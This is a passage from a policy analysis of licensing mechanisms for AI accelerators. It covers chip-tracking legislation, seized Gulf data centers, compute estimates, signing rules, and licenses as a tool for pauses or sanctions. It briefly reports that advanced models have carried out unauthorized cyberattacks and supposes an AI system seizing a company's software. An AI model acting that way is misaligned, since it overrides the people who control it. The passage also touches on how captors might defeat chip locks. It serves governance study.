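- Within the same year, it must require reports to the Bureau of Industry and Security when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is still where it should be, or when there are signs of tampering. Companies get reasonable time to check and repair the mechanism first.
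- Within two years, it must assess stronger mechanisms. It may then take up to two more years to require them.
- It may keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip, but does not have to.

Eastland's sources said the bills had changed little in the final negotiations. The Semiconductor Industry Association had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, that it could implement the requirements. Foster said the company put nothing in writing.

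The definition is broad enough that Commerce could perhaps accept an operating license tied to a location check as one of the mechanisms. But the bill requires verification, which a company could provide through audits that don't shut off any chips. If the bill became law in December 2026, the basic mechanisms would be due by December 2027, and any stronger ones could come as late as December 2030.

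## Licenses as protection when a host state seizes a data center

Unlike smuggling, a seizure changes who controls the chips without moving them. Suppose an American company supplies 100,000 accelerators to a data center abroad, where an American AI developer uses them. After a coup or a diplomatic break, the local government sends soldiers to the site, dismisses the foreign staff and keeps the machines.

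A location check would not detect a seizure, because every chip is still at its registered address. The issuer would probably hear of an open seizure within hours, much sooner than it would hear of a smuggled shipment. A quiet takeover is harder to notice, since officials could make the remaining staff request licenses as usual. The issuer could guard against this by requiring the foreign developer to confirm each renewal from the developer's home country.

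### Data centers in the Gulf

Three projects in the Gulf show how many chips a government could take:

| Project | Planned size | Latest reports |
|---|---|---|
| UAE-US AI Campus, Abu Dhabi | 5 gigawatts | Everything beyond the first gigawatt is still on paper |
| Stargate UAE, the campus's first phase | 1 gigawatt, $30 billion | First 200 megawatts due in 2026 |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | More than 6 gigawatts | Seeking $2.5 billion from investors; Humain says it is on schedule |

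The Emirati figures come from The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) and The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. The Saudi figures come from Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects that the first 200 megawatts will provide the computing capacity of 253,000 H100s by December 2026, and that the full gigawatt will provide the capacity of about 2 million by early 2028. Both projections rely on satellite images from November 2025 or earlier. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* gives a higher figure for 2026, 500 megawatts.

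Epoch AI thinks the Emirati company G42 probably owns the chips and OpenAI will use them. The Straits Times reports that G42 is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. The government might therefore be able to take over the cluster without soldiers, by ordering a change in who may use it. The license issuer would then have to decide whether, for example, reserving half the chips for the Emirati armed forces counted as a seizure.

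The published security terms are mostly about monitoring. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the authorization conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them, and the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged the department to publish them. G42 says it intends to verify the chips' location and physical control, screen staff, log access and track computing use cryptographically. The embassy says a pilot system gives American partners a real-time view of the chips. Neither mentions a way to stop the chips. A new government could switch off the monitoring, which would alert Washington but leave the chips running.

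So far the danger to these sites has come from missiles and drones. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. Iran's armed forces released a video in April that named Stargate UAE as a potential target. In October Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, warned that data centers across the region could be targets if the war resumed. Emirati officials are now considering several smaller sites, some of them underground, with air defenses. A license cannot protect a building from a missile, but it could give the supplier's government an alternative to bombing a captured site.

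### What a captor could compute

The gain depends on the residual running time. Take 30 days, 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second at most, and a training program that achieves 30 percent of that speed. A captor gets

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.30 × 30 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 7.8 × 10^25 operations

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. A captor could therefore do nearly four times as much computation before the chips stopped. With today's better training methods, the computation used for GPT-4 would produce a stronger model, though probably one well behind the leading models of 2026.

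A size of 100,000 chips is realistic. SiliconANGLE (2025), citing Reuters, gave about that many GPUs for Stargate UAE. Newer chips do the work of several H100s, however, so the next table adds Epoch AI's projections and treats each H100-equivalent as one chip:

| Residual running time | 100,000 chips | 253,000 (first 200 megawatts) | 2.02 million (full gigawatt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 7.8 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
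| 17 days | 4.4 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 8.9 × 10^26 |
| 30 days | 7.8 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 |

With three days of running time left, a captor of 100,000 chips gets a little over a third of GPT-4's training computation. A captor of the full gigawatt would get twice as much in three days as the smaller site provides in 30. To keep a captor below GPT-4's total, the remaining running time could be at most about eight days for 100,000 chips, three days for the first 200 megawatts and less than 10 hours for the full gigawatt. An issuer that cares about this threshold would have to shorten its licenses as the site grows, which would give the largest customers the least time to repair a broken renewal system. Even a three-day limit allows only a two-day margin with daily licenses.

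These figures apply if the host government starts training immediately. After expelling the foreign engineers, it would need time to gain control of the software and find people who can run a large training job. If that took two weeks, a 30-day allowance would yield about 4 × 10^25 operations, and a three-day allowance would expire before training began.

The delay helps only if the allowance runs down in the meantime. Dated licenses expire during the standoff, and licenses that count clock cycles run down whether or not the chip is doing useful work. Petrie's security blocks subtract only the operations they perform, so a captor could leave the chips idle but powered for months and use the whole allowance later. A license that covered 30 days of work at top speed would let the captor perform all of its roughly 2.6 × 10^26 operations, however inefficiently the chips ran. For a site at risk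 of seizure, the issuer would do better to limit both the work and the time.

### Cutting the power before leaving

Both of Petrie's designs erase the allowance when the chips power off, so a departing operator who shuts down the site cuts the total computation available to the seizing state from 7.8 × 10^25 operations to zero, whether the licenses ran for three days or 30.

The operator must also destroy any unused licenses. Under the firmware design, three of Petrie's sample licenses stored on each chip would let the site run for about 20 more days, or 5.3 × 10^25 operations in total. The security blocks avoid this problem because old licenses don't work on them after a restart.

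A captor who knows how the chips work will take the switches and generators first. Local staff may be afraid to cut the power, especially if their families live in the country. The operator could cut it from abroad through its management software, but only until the captor disconnects the network. The operator could also program the servers to shut down after several hours without contact, but then an ordinary network failure would also shut down a site that had not been seized.

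In a region at war, a strike that cut a data center's power would erase the allowances even if the building were undamaged. The issuer would then have to decide whether to send new licenses without being sure who controlled the site.

### What the captor keeps

| Asset | Does a lapse protect it? | What else could |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the chips after the lapse | Yes, until someone defeats the lock | Tamper-resistant packaging |
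| A model trained before the lapse | No | Shorter licenses, or cutting the power |
| The developer's model weights | No | Encryption that only approved chips can undo |
| Customers' data | No | Encryption keys kept abroad |
| Building, cooling and power supply | No | A claim for compensation |

The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, may be worth more to an AI developer than the chips. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other suitable hardware, so disabling the original chips achieves little. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, suggest that secure processors attached to AI chips could block the transfer of weights to any device outside an approved group. If the weights were readable only inside that group, the host state would also lose access to the model when the chips' licenses lapsed. Until then, it could still use the model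 and collect its answers to train an imitation on other chips.

The host state also keeps the power supply. New AI campuses in the United States can wait years for a grid connection, so a building with a gigawatt of power and cooling is valuable even after its chips stop working. The state could install chips from another supplier.

The case for licensing here is weakest on how long the lock would hold. A state that openly attacks chips in its possession is a harder opponent than the covert project Petrie mainly had in mind. At the $25,000 per H100 used earlier, 100,000 chips are worth $2.5 billion. A government could spend $1 billion developing an attack and another $10,000 on each chip, and still spend less than the chips are worth. It would also have thousands of chips it could ruin while practicing the attack. The license may therefore only delay the captor, although a year's delay matters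 because newer chips soon make old ones less valuable.

### The reported off-switch in Taiwan

Chipmaking offers a precedent for disabling equipment in a captured factory. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that ASML and TSMC could disable the most advanced chipmaking machines in Taiwan if China invaded. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines, and TSMC uses them. ASML had reportedly assured Dutch officials that it could shut them down remotely. Both companies declined to comment.

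An invader could try to block a remote shutdown command by cutting the network. But the machines need frequent servicing and parts from ASML and would probably fail without them even if the command never arrived. This need works somewhat like a license that the owner must keep renewing.

AI chips depend much less on their maker. At the failure rates given earlier, a site without spare parts would lose about 9 to 11 percent of its chips in the first year. A captor could run the rest for years, so an issuer cannot rely on breakdowns to stop the captor and would need the license to do so.

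TSMC would presumably want to keep its factories from an invader and could help shut them down, whereas the probable owner of the chips at Stargate UAE answers to a member of the government that might take them over.

### Why a host state might refuse

To the host state, the same license looks like a way for a foreign government to shut the data center down. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that Stargate UAE will have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced AI models. If those agencies relied on it, a refusal to renew the license could disrupt ordinary public services. The UAE could not easily turn to another supplier, because it agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips.

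A refusal to renew a license might have nothing to do with the data center. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services for Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Reuters reported that Microsoft restored the services about a week later, after Nayara went to court in Delhi. A chip with seven days left on its license might barely have outlasted that dispute. A country's political standing can change too. In July 2026 the United States moved the UAE into A:5, an export control category for trusted partners, and a later administration could move it out.

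A host state can also benefit from licensing. Foreign investors worry that a government may promise to respect their property and then take it. That promise is easier to believe if seized chips soon stop working, so the country may attract more investment or get better chips. The UAE already offers another kind of guarantee. It has promised $1.4 trillion to its partnership with the United States, including investment in American data centers, and Washington could freeze those assets after a seizure. Licenses would add more protection in a country with few assets abroad, or under a revolutionary government that did not care about losing them.

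### Sharing the power to refuse

Aarne and Petrie propose that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running, so that all of them would have to agree to disable it. The table compares this with stricter signing rules, if the supplier's government, the host and a third state held the keys:

| Signatures needed | Supplier's government refuses in an unrelated dispute | Host seizes the data center |
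|---|---|---|
| Supplier's only | Chips stop | Chips stop |
| Any one of the three | Chips run | Chips run |
| Both supplier's and host's | Chips stop | Chips stop |
| Any two of the three | Third state decides | Third state decides |

Every rule gives the same result in both columns because in either crisis the host wants the chips to run, the supplier's government refuses to sign, and the chips have no information about which side is in the right. Only the third state can treat the two cases differently, so the remedy depends on that state's judgment and independence. A third state that buys its own chips from the same supplier might be afraid to sign against the supplier's wishes, and one that needs the host's oil might sign even after a seizure.

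The third state would also have to decide before the chips stopped, and with 17 days of residual running time, a delay would hurt the host. Aarne and Petrie discuss a similar deadlock over firmware updates, which in their example expire after three months. A majority of the signers could extend the old version, so that no single state could block the others. They point out that with only three signers, two could still coerce the third. A three-month extension of operating licenses would help a host in an unrelated dispute, but after a seizure it would give the captor of 100,000 chips another 2.3 × 10^26 operations.

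A signer could also cheat by secretly authorizing chips for the captor. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each signer's key in a tamper-resistant processor that numbers its signatures, but leave the details to further research.

The supplier and the host could instead agree in advance when the issuer may refuse to issue licenses. The contract might allow refusal after an expropriation, the expulsion of inspectors or the removal of chips, but not over a trade dispute. The chips cannot enforce this, because the issuer can break the contract by sending no licenses. Arbitration could award the host money, but probably long after its services had stopped. To give the host some protection in the meantime, the issuer could deposit three months of signed licenses with a neutral party, which would release them if the refusal broke the contract. This works with Petrie's numbered licenses but not with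 nonces, and it again depends on the neutral party's judgment in a crisis.

A remedy is more likely to work in a crisis if it needs no decision at the time. The baseline of permitted computations described earlier would let hospitals and ministries keep using approved models however the dispute ended. Aarne and Petrie expect such a baseline to be very hard to build into early versions of the hardware. The baseline would also leave the host state with 100,000 chips for running approved models. A supplier worried only about the training of new models might accept that, but one worried about military use probably would not.

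## Withholding licenses from many chips at once, as an emergency pause or a sanction

An issuer that can refuse licenses to one smuggler can also refuse them to everyone. If it stopped issuing licenses, every licensed accelerator would halt within weeks. Governments might want such a pause after a warning that AI systems under development were becoming uncontrollable. The issuer could also refuse licenses only to one country's or company's chips, as a sanction for breaking an agreement or for something unrelated to AI. A pause would also halt chips in the issuer's own country, whereas a sanction would leave them running and give the target a strong reason to bypass the licensing mechanism.

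### What the proposals would stop

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* describes a temporary halt to training runs above a set amount of computation, and mentions 10^25 operations as a possible starting ceiling. A panel of experts would lower the ceiling as training methods improved. Offline licensing would work alongside a chip registry, export controls and limits on chip production. License renewals could be automatic in normal times, but the issuer would refuse them if a chip moved to a prohibited country, its owner was barred or export rules changed. These grounds for refusal are closer to sanctions than to a general pause.

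Withholding licenses is also indiscriminate. It stops a chatbot or a weather model as well as the training of a dangerous system, because a chip's meter does not measure the size of the training run the chip is part of.

Aarne and Petrie distinguish two ways of enforcing rules on chips. A ruleset binds every chip equally and predictably, while "discretionary" enforcement, which includes operating licenses, lets an authority restrict particular users' chips as it sees fit. They treat licenses as a supplement to an international agreement and warn that governments could abuse them. One narrow use they suggest is for chips reported missing. A government that wanted to cheat could claim that several thousand chips had been lost in transit and run them in a secret data center. If the other parties could confirm that the missing chips were getting no licenses, a real loss would not have to wreck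 the agreement.

Koopmanschap and Barten give licensing a smaller role. Of the eight proposals they compared in July 2026, four include kill switches and three include licensing. In the system they consider technically sufficient, every chip sits in a monitored building, and as a last resort the operator cuts power to the whole building from a single point. This works immediately and needs no special chip. Licensing would mainly reduce the inspectors' work. Koopmanschap and Barten leave aside legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, which make up much of the case against a mass halt.

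A government can stop data centers on its own territory without licenses, by ordering the owners to shut down and sending the police if they refuse. Licenses would matter most in places where nobody is both willing and able to cut a data center's power.

### Calls to slow down and the American refusal

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted 1,134 signatures at the launch, and Willison, a software developer and blogger, later reported 1,324. The letter says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated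 research* notes that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories' difficulty is that no single company can risk slowing down alone.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing in September that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published at the end of November, sets out five principles for legislation, which La Nación lists in *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. One would let regulators block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. Another would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a model could build its own successor without human involvement.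 All five apply to companies and models, not chips. Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

The US government has refused to slow development. In September President Trump blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and said he did not want to lose the American lead over China, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reported a softer tone on 9 November. Ten days later he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "anything to control and stifle SI", his abbreviation for super intelligence. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that he also rejected "globalist" regulation in that sentence, while Business Standard's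 *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* gives the word as "robust". A mass halt under an international body would fit either description.

The US government has preferred voluntary measures. Six technology companies signed an accord with Trump in September, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The Democrats will control Congress from January and want stricter rules, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that they will have difficulty getting them.

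The same government is much more willing to use chips and models to apply pressure. Days before the Shenzhen speech, it moved to limit Chinese companies' remote use of American chips in several other countries. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had to suspend two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Fortune. American officials therefore already have ways to stop particular models and customers. Unlike a general pause, which would reverse that policy, withholding licenses as a sanction would extend it.

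### How a pause would unfold

A pause begins when the issuer stops signing. Suppose that it has spread renewal dates evenly, that all chips run around the clock and that no customer has licenses in reserve. With the license length D, the renewal margin m and the grace period G defined earlier, no chip stops for the first m + G days. The share of chips still running on day t then falls in a straight line:

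1 − (t − m − G) ÷ D

The last chip stops m + G + D days after licenses are first withheld, where m is the margin, G is the grace period and D is the license length. With weekly licenses, a seven-day margin and three days of grace, every chip runs for at least 10 days, half have stopped after 13.5 days, and the last stops on day 17.

Under the weekly setting, each chip runs for 13.5 more days on average before stopping, so 20 million chips would run for a total of 270 million chip-days. At 10^15 operations a second and 30 percent efficiency, that comes to about 7 × 10^27 operations, or about 350 times the estimated computation used to train GPT-4.

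The straight line describes the whole stock of chips. A developer racing to finish one training run would do better than the line suggests, because it could save the model and restart it on the chips whose licenses expire last. The run that most worried the issuer could therefore be among the last to stop. In a company with 1 million accelerators, about 143,000 would have licenses valid until the final day. Running those chips for sixteen days would yield about 5.9 × 10^25 operations, nearly six times the example ceiling of 10^25.

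An issuer could prepare for a pause by shortening licenses when concern rises. It would let each chip's margin run down to one day and then send one-day licenses. A chip renewed just before the change would take 13 days to reach the new schedule, and no honest customer would lose any running time. After that, a full stop would take five days instead of 17, but the longest outage that every chip could survive would fall from 10 days to four.

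### Ordering a power cycle

Both of Petrie's designs erase the allowance at power-off, so a government could make a pause take effect sooner by ordering data centers to switch their accelerators off and on again. The chips would then need new licenses, which the issuer would be withholding. Under the firmware design, the operator would also have to delete any licenses stored for later use.

Suppose that the five American companies that own about 70 percent of the world's AI computing capacity obeyed within a day, all the chips were licensed, and everyone else ignored the order. The weekly setting then gives:

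| Day after the decision | Chips running without a power cycle | Chips running if 70 percent restart on day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 30% |
| 10 | 100% | 30% |
| 12 | 71% | 21% |
| 14 | 43% | 13% |
| 16 | 14% | 4% |
| 17 | 0% | 0% |

The average chip would run for 4.75 days after the decision instead of 13.5.

An order to restart chips makes a pause harder to undo than an order to stop using them, though a company that obeys one would presumably obey the other. A company that merely stopped its training run could resume a week later if it lost patience or suspected a competitor of cheating. After a restart, it would need the issuer's signature to resume, as would a rogue employee or an AI system that had gained control of the company's software.

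The difficulty of undoing a pause is a disadvantage if the warning that prompted it proves false. If each chip has 1,000 security blocks, restarting 20 million chips takes 20 billion signatures, which an issuer producing 500,000 a second would need about 11 hours to generate. Chips with the firmware design would need only one signature each, but every restart would use up one of the limited number of fuses on each chip.

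### How much of the chip stock a pause would reach

A pause stops only the chips that check licenses. If the stock of chips doubles every T months and every new chip carries the mechanism, the share covered t months after the first licensed chips ship is

1 − 2^(−t ÷ T)

With a doubling time of 10 months, half the stock is covered after 10 months and three quarters after 20. The nine-month doubling used earlier in the estimates of the chip stock makes coverage slightly faster. Neither figure is certain to hold for years, so the table includes a slower case:

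| Months after the first licensed chips | Doubling every 9 months | Doubling every 10 months | Doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54% | 50% | 32% |
| 20 | 79% | 75% | 54% |
| 30 | 90% | 88% | 69% |
| 48 | 98% | 96% | 84% |

Ansari cites an estimate that the mechanism, once developed, would take another four years to spread widely enough. Judging by the last row, that seems reasonable as long as the stock of chips keeps growing fast.

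These percentages overstate how much a pause would achieve, because the old chips would keep running as new ones arrived. At the nine-month pace, the stock would be about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 200 million by the middle of 2028, the earliest that licensed chips could ship on the CNAS report's fastest schedule. Eighteen months later the mechanism would cover three quarters of the stock, but the other quarter would be those 200 million, minus any that had broken down. A pause would leave about four times today's computing capacity running. Training a model with 10^26 operations takes 100,000 H100-equivalents about 39 days at 30 percent efficiency, so a tiny fraction of the old stock could do it.

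Limits on chip production would slow coverage further. If output stopped growing on the day the first licensed chips shipped, it would take about 13 months for licensed chips to make up half the stock and 39 months to make up three quarters. A regime that combined production caps with licensing, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests, would have to accept this delay or deal with the old chips directly.

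There are two ways to bring existing chips under licensing. One is Petrie's firmware update, which would work on large companies that wanted to comply, but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* rates its resistance to tampering as low. Aarne and Petrie propose the other, a census of older chips based on manufacturers' records, followed by extra oversight and, where possible, a recall to add the licensing mechanism. They would probably exempt gaming GPUs, reasoning that too few exist for anyone to gather a large cluster of them unnoticed.

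A census would miss hidden chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider such chips the weak point of every agreement they studied. If 1 percent of the 4.5 million chips with Chinese, smaller or unknown owners were in one unlicensed building, they could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 86 days.

Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged major safety legislation or global cooperation unlikely before a serious incident. If governments ordered licensed chips only after that incident, the chips would arrive years too late to help with it.

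### Ordinary AI services

A pause intended to stop dangerous training would also cut off AI for hospitals, banks and everyone else who relies on it. The issuer could keep renewing licenses for data centers that only run trained models. But the same chips can usually both train and run models, so a developer could move a training run to an exempt data center, and the issuer would need inspectors or reliable reports from the chips to detect it.

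Aarne and Petrie suggest making the difference permanent by separating chips for research from chips for use. Refusing licenses would halt the research chips, while the others would fall back on the baseline of permitted computations described earlier, which rules out research. They also describe a system in which rules can only loosen over time. After a major incident had halted advanced research, new chips would at first run only approved models, and the authorities would add exceptions as they learned which work was safe. Almost all the world's chips would lack these restrictions when the system began, and owners could not be forced to install security fixes.

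Even a perfect division between chips used for research and chips that run finished models might exempt the wrong chips. The July letter asks for ways to pace *automated* AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research. Those systems are finished models that write code and plan experiments on the same kind of chips that answer customers' questions. An issuer worried about this would have to either restrict what the models do, which a license cannot measure, or halt ordinary services too.

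### False alarms

The slow start of a pause is useful when the warning might be mistaken. Under the weekly setting, the issuer could stop signing licenses on the day of the warning, investigate for 10 days and resume before any chip stopped. Operators would have less protection against an ordinary outage until their margins recovered.

After that, the cost rises quickly. If renewals resumed on day 30, the average chip would have been idle for 16.5 days. If each chip cost $25,000 and that cost were spread over five years, the idle time would waste about $4.5 billion across 20 million chips. This counts only the hardware, and the interrupted services would probably be worth much more.

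The same delay makes licenses useless against a fast emergency. AP notes that advanced models have already carried out unauthorized cyberattacks. An attack like that could be over before the first license lapsed, so the operator would have to shut the chips down directly. Licenses are better suited to dangers that build up over weeks or months, such as a training run that should not be finished.

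Lifting a pause carries its own risk, because developers would resume with more computing than they had before if factories kept producing chips. If the stock doubles every nine months, it would grow by about 59 percent during a six-month pause, and all the new chips would come into use at once when the pause ended. Developers might also have worked out better methods on paper in the meantime. Limits on production would prevent the buildup of chips, but only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include them.

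### Stockpiles and unlicensed chips

Once owners believed a pause was possible, they would try to stockpile licenses. The defenses described earlier would limit this, but if the issuer let owners hold a reserve for outages, the pause would not take effect until that reserve ran out.

Chips without a license check would also become more valuable. A company might keep old accelerators in service longer, or buy from a manufacturer outside the scheme. A country under threat of sanctions would have a stronger reason to build its own chips. Aarne and Petrie think that a state able to make advanced chips could leave an agreement this way only gradually, giving others time to react, and they note that no state has the whole supply chain at home. Koopmanschap and Barten add that a secret factory for advanced chips is infeasible today. These are good arguments against a sudden escape, but over 10 years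 a target could build a lot of chipmaking capacity, partly in response to the threat.

A sanctioned company could respond much faster by renting chips elsewhere, and the license issuer could detect this only with the cloud companies' help. A sanction on a whole country would also cut off its data centers' foreign customers, who had done nothing wrong.

### Who may decide

The companies that build AI are poor judges of when to stop. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed Amodei's criticism of the race between companies but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to go public. A pause could protect the leading company or rescue one that had fallen behind. Senator Elizabeth Warren made a similar argument about chipmakers this month, saying that Nvidia showed why technology executives cannot police themselves.

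Among governments, the signing rule decides who can stop the chips. Suppose that five major states hold keys:

| Signatures a chip needs | Who can impose a worldwide pause | Who can sanction one country |
|---|---|---|
| One particular government's | That government alone | That government alone |
| The government where the chip is | All governments together | Nobody outside the country |
| Any one of the five | All five together | All five together, so none of them can be a target |
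| Any three of the five | Any three together | Any three together |
| All five | Any one alone | Any one alone |

Aarne and Petrie propose that any one signature be enough for a license, so a single state that preferred to race could keep every chip in the world running. They acknowledge an argument for the opposite rule, under which each state could stop AI development alone. If the technology could endanger everyone, perhaps it should continue only with the consent of every major power. Such a veto would be easier to accept if it covered only research chips.

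A state could abuse its veto by refusing to sign new licenses until it won concessions, while everyone's existing licenses ran out. Worse, a state that had secretly bypassed the licensing lock on its own chips could refuse to sign and keep computing while its rivals had to stop.

As a compromise, a small emergency committee could have the power to begin a pause on its own, because under the weekly setting no chips stop during the first 10 days without renewals. The signers would have to confirm the pause before day 10, or renewals would resume automatically. That gives them little time, but if the committee had to persuade five governments first, the time spent negotiating would be added to the 17 days.

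### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

A worldwide pause would hurt the United States more than any other country. About 72 percent of the computing capacity added since 2022 has gone there, while Chinese companies own about 5.5 percent of the chips in the estimates that Koopmanschap and Barten use. For every licensed Chinese chip that stopped, about 13 American ones would stop, and chips made in China would keep running unless China joined. A U.S. threat to halt everyone's chips would therefore be hard to believe unless the U.S. government feared AI more than it feared China.

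Aarne and Petrie model this choice for two rival powers that have agreed to restrain AI development. Call the value of keeping the agreement 1 and the value of winning an AI race U. P is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and W is the chance that the side that breaks the agreement first wins. Neither side gains by breaking it if

U × (1 − P) × W < 1

In the main example, winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent. The agreement then holds as long as neither side thinks it has more than a 74 percent chance of winning. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, the limit falls to 56 percent.

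The leading country is the hardest to persuade to stop. If it had an 80 percent chance of winning by its own estimate and valued victory 1.5 times as much as stopping, it would prefer to stop only if it put the risk of catastrophe above 17 percent. If it valued victory twice as much as stopping, the threshold would be 37.5 percent. Amodei has said that there is a one in four chance of AI's future going very badly, which would justify stopping in the first case and racing in the second. The model treats losing the race as no better than catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie concede that a real government would rather lose to a rival than see a nuclear war, which would make racing more tempting than it is in their model.

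A sanction costs the sender less than an emergency pause because its own chips keep running. The sender would still lose sales, and every other buyer would learn that their chips could stop in a political dispute. A government might accept this to stop an enemy from building weapons, but probably not to win a tariff dispute. Using the threat even once would push buyers toward chips that don't need licenses, so the threat would weaken with each use.

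The suspension of Anthropic's models suggests that the American government will accept some harm to its own companies when it considers a risk serious. But the suspension covered two models for a few weeks, and the government could restore access and keep its full power to suspend them again.
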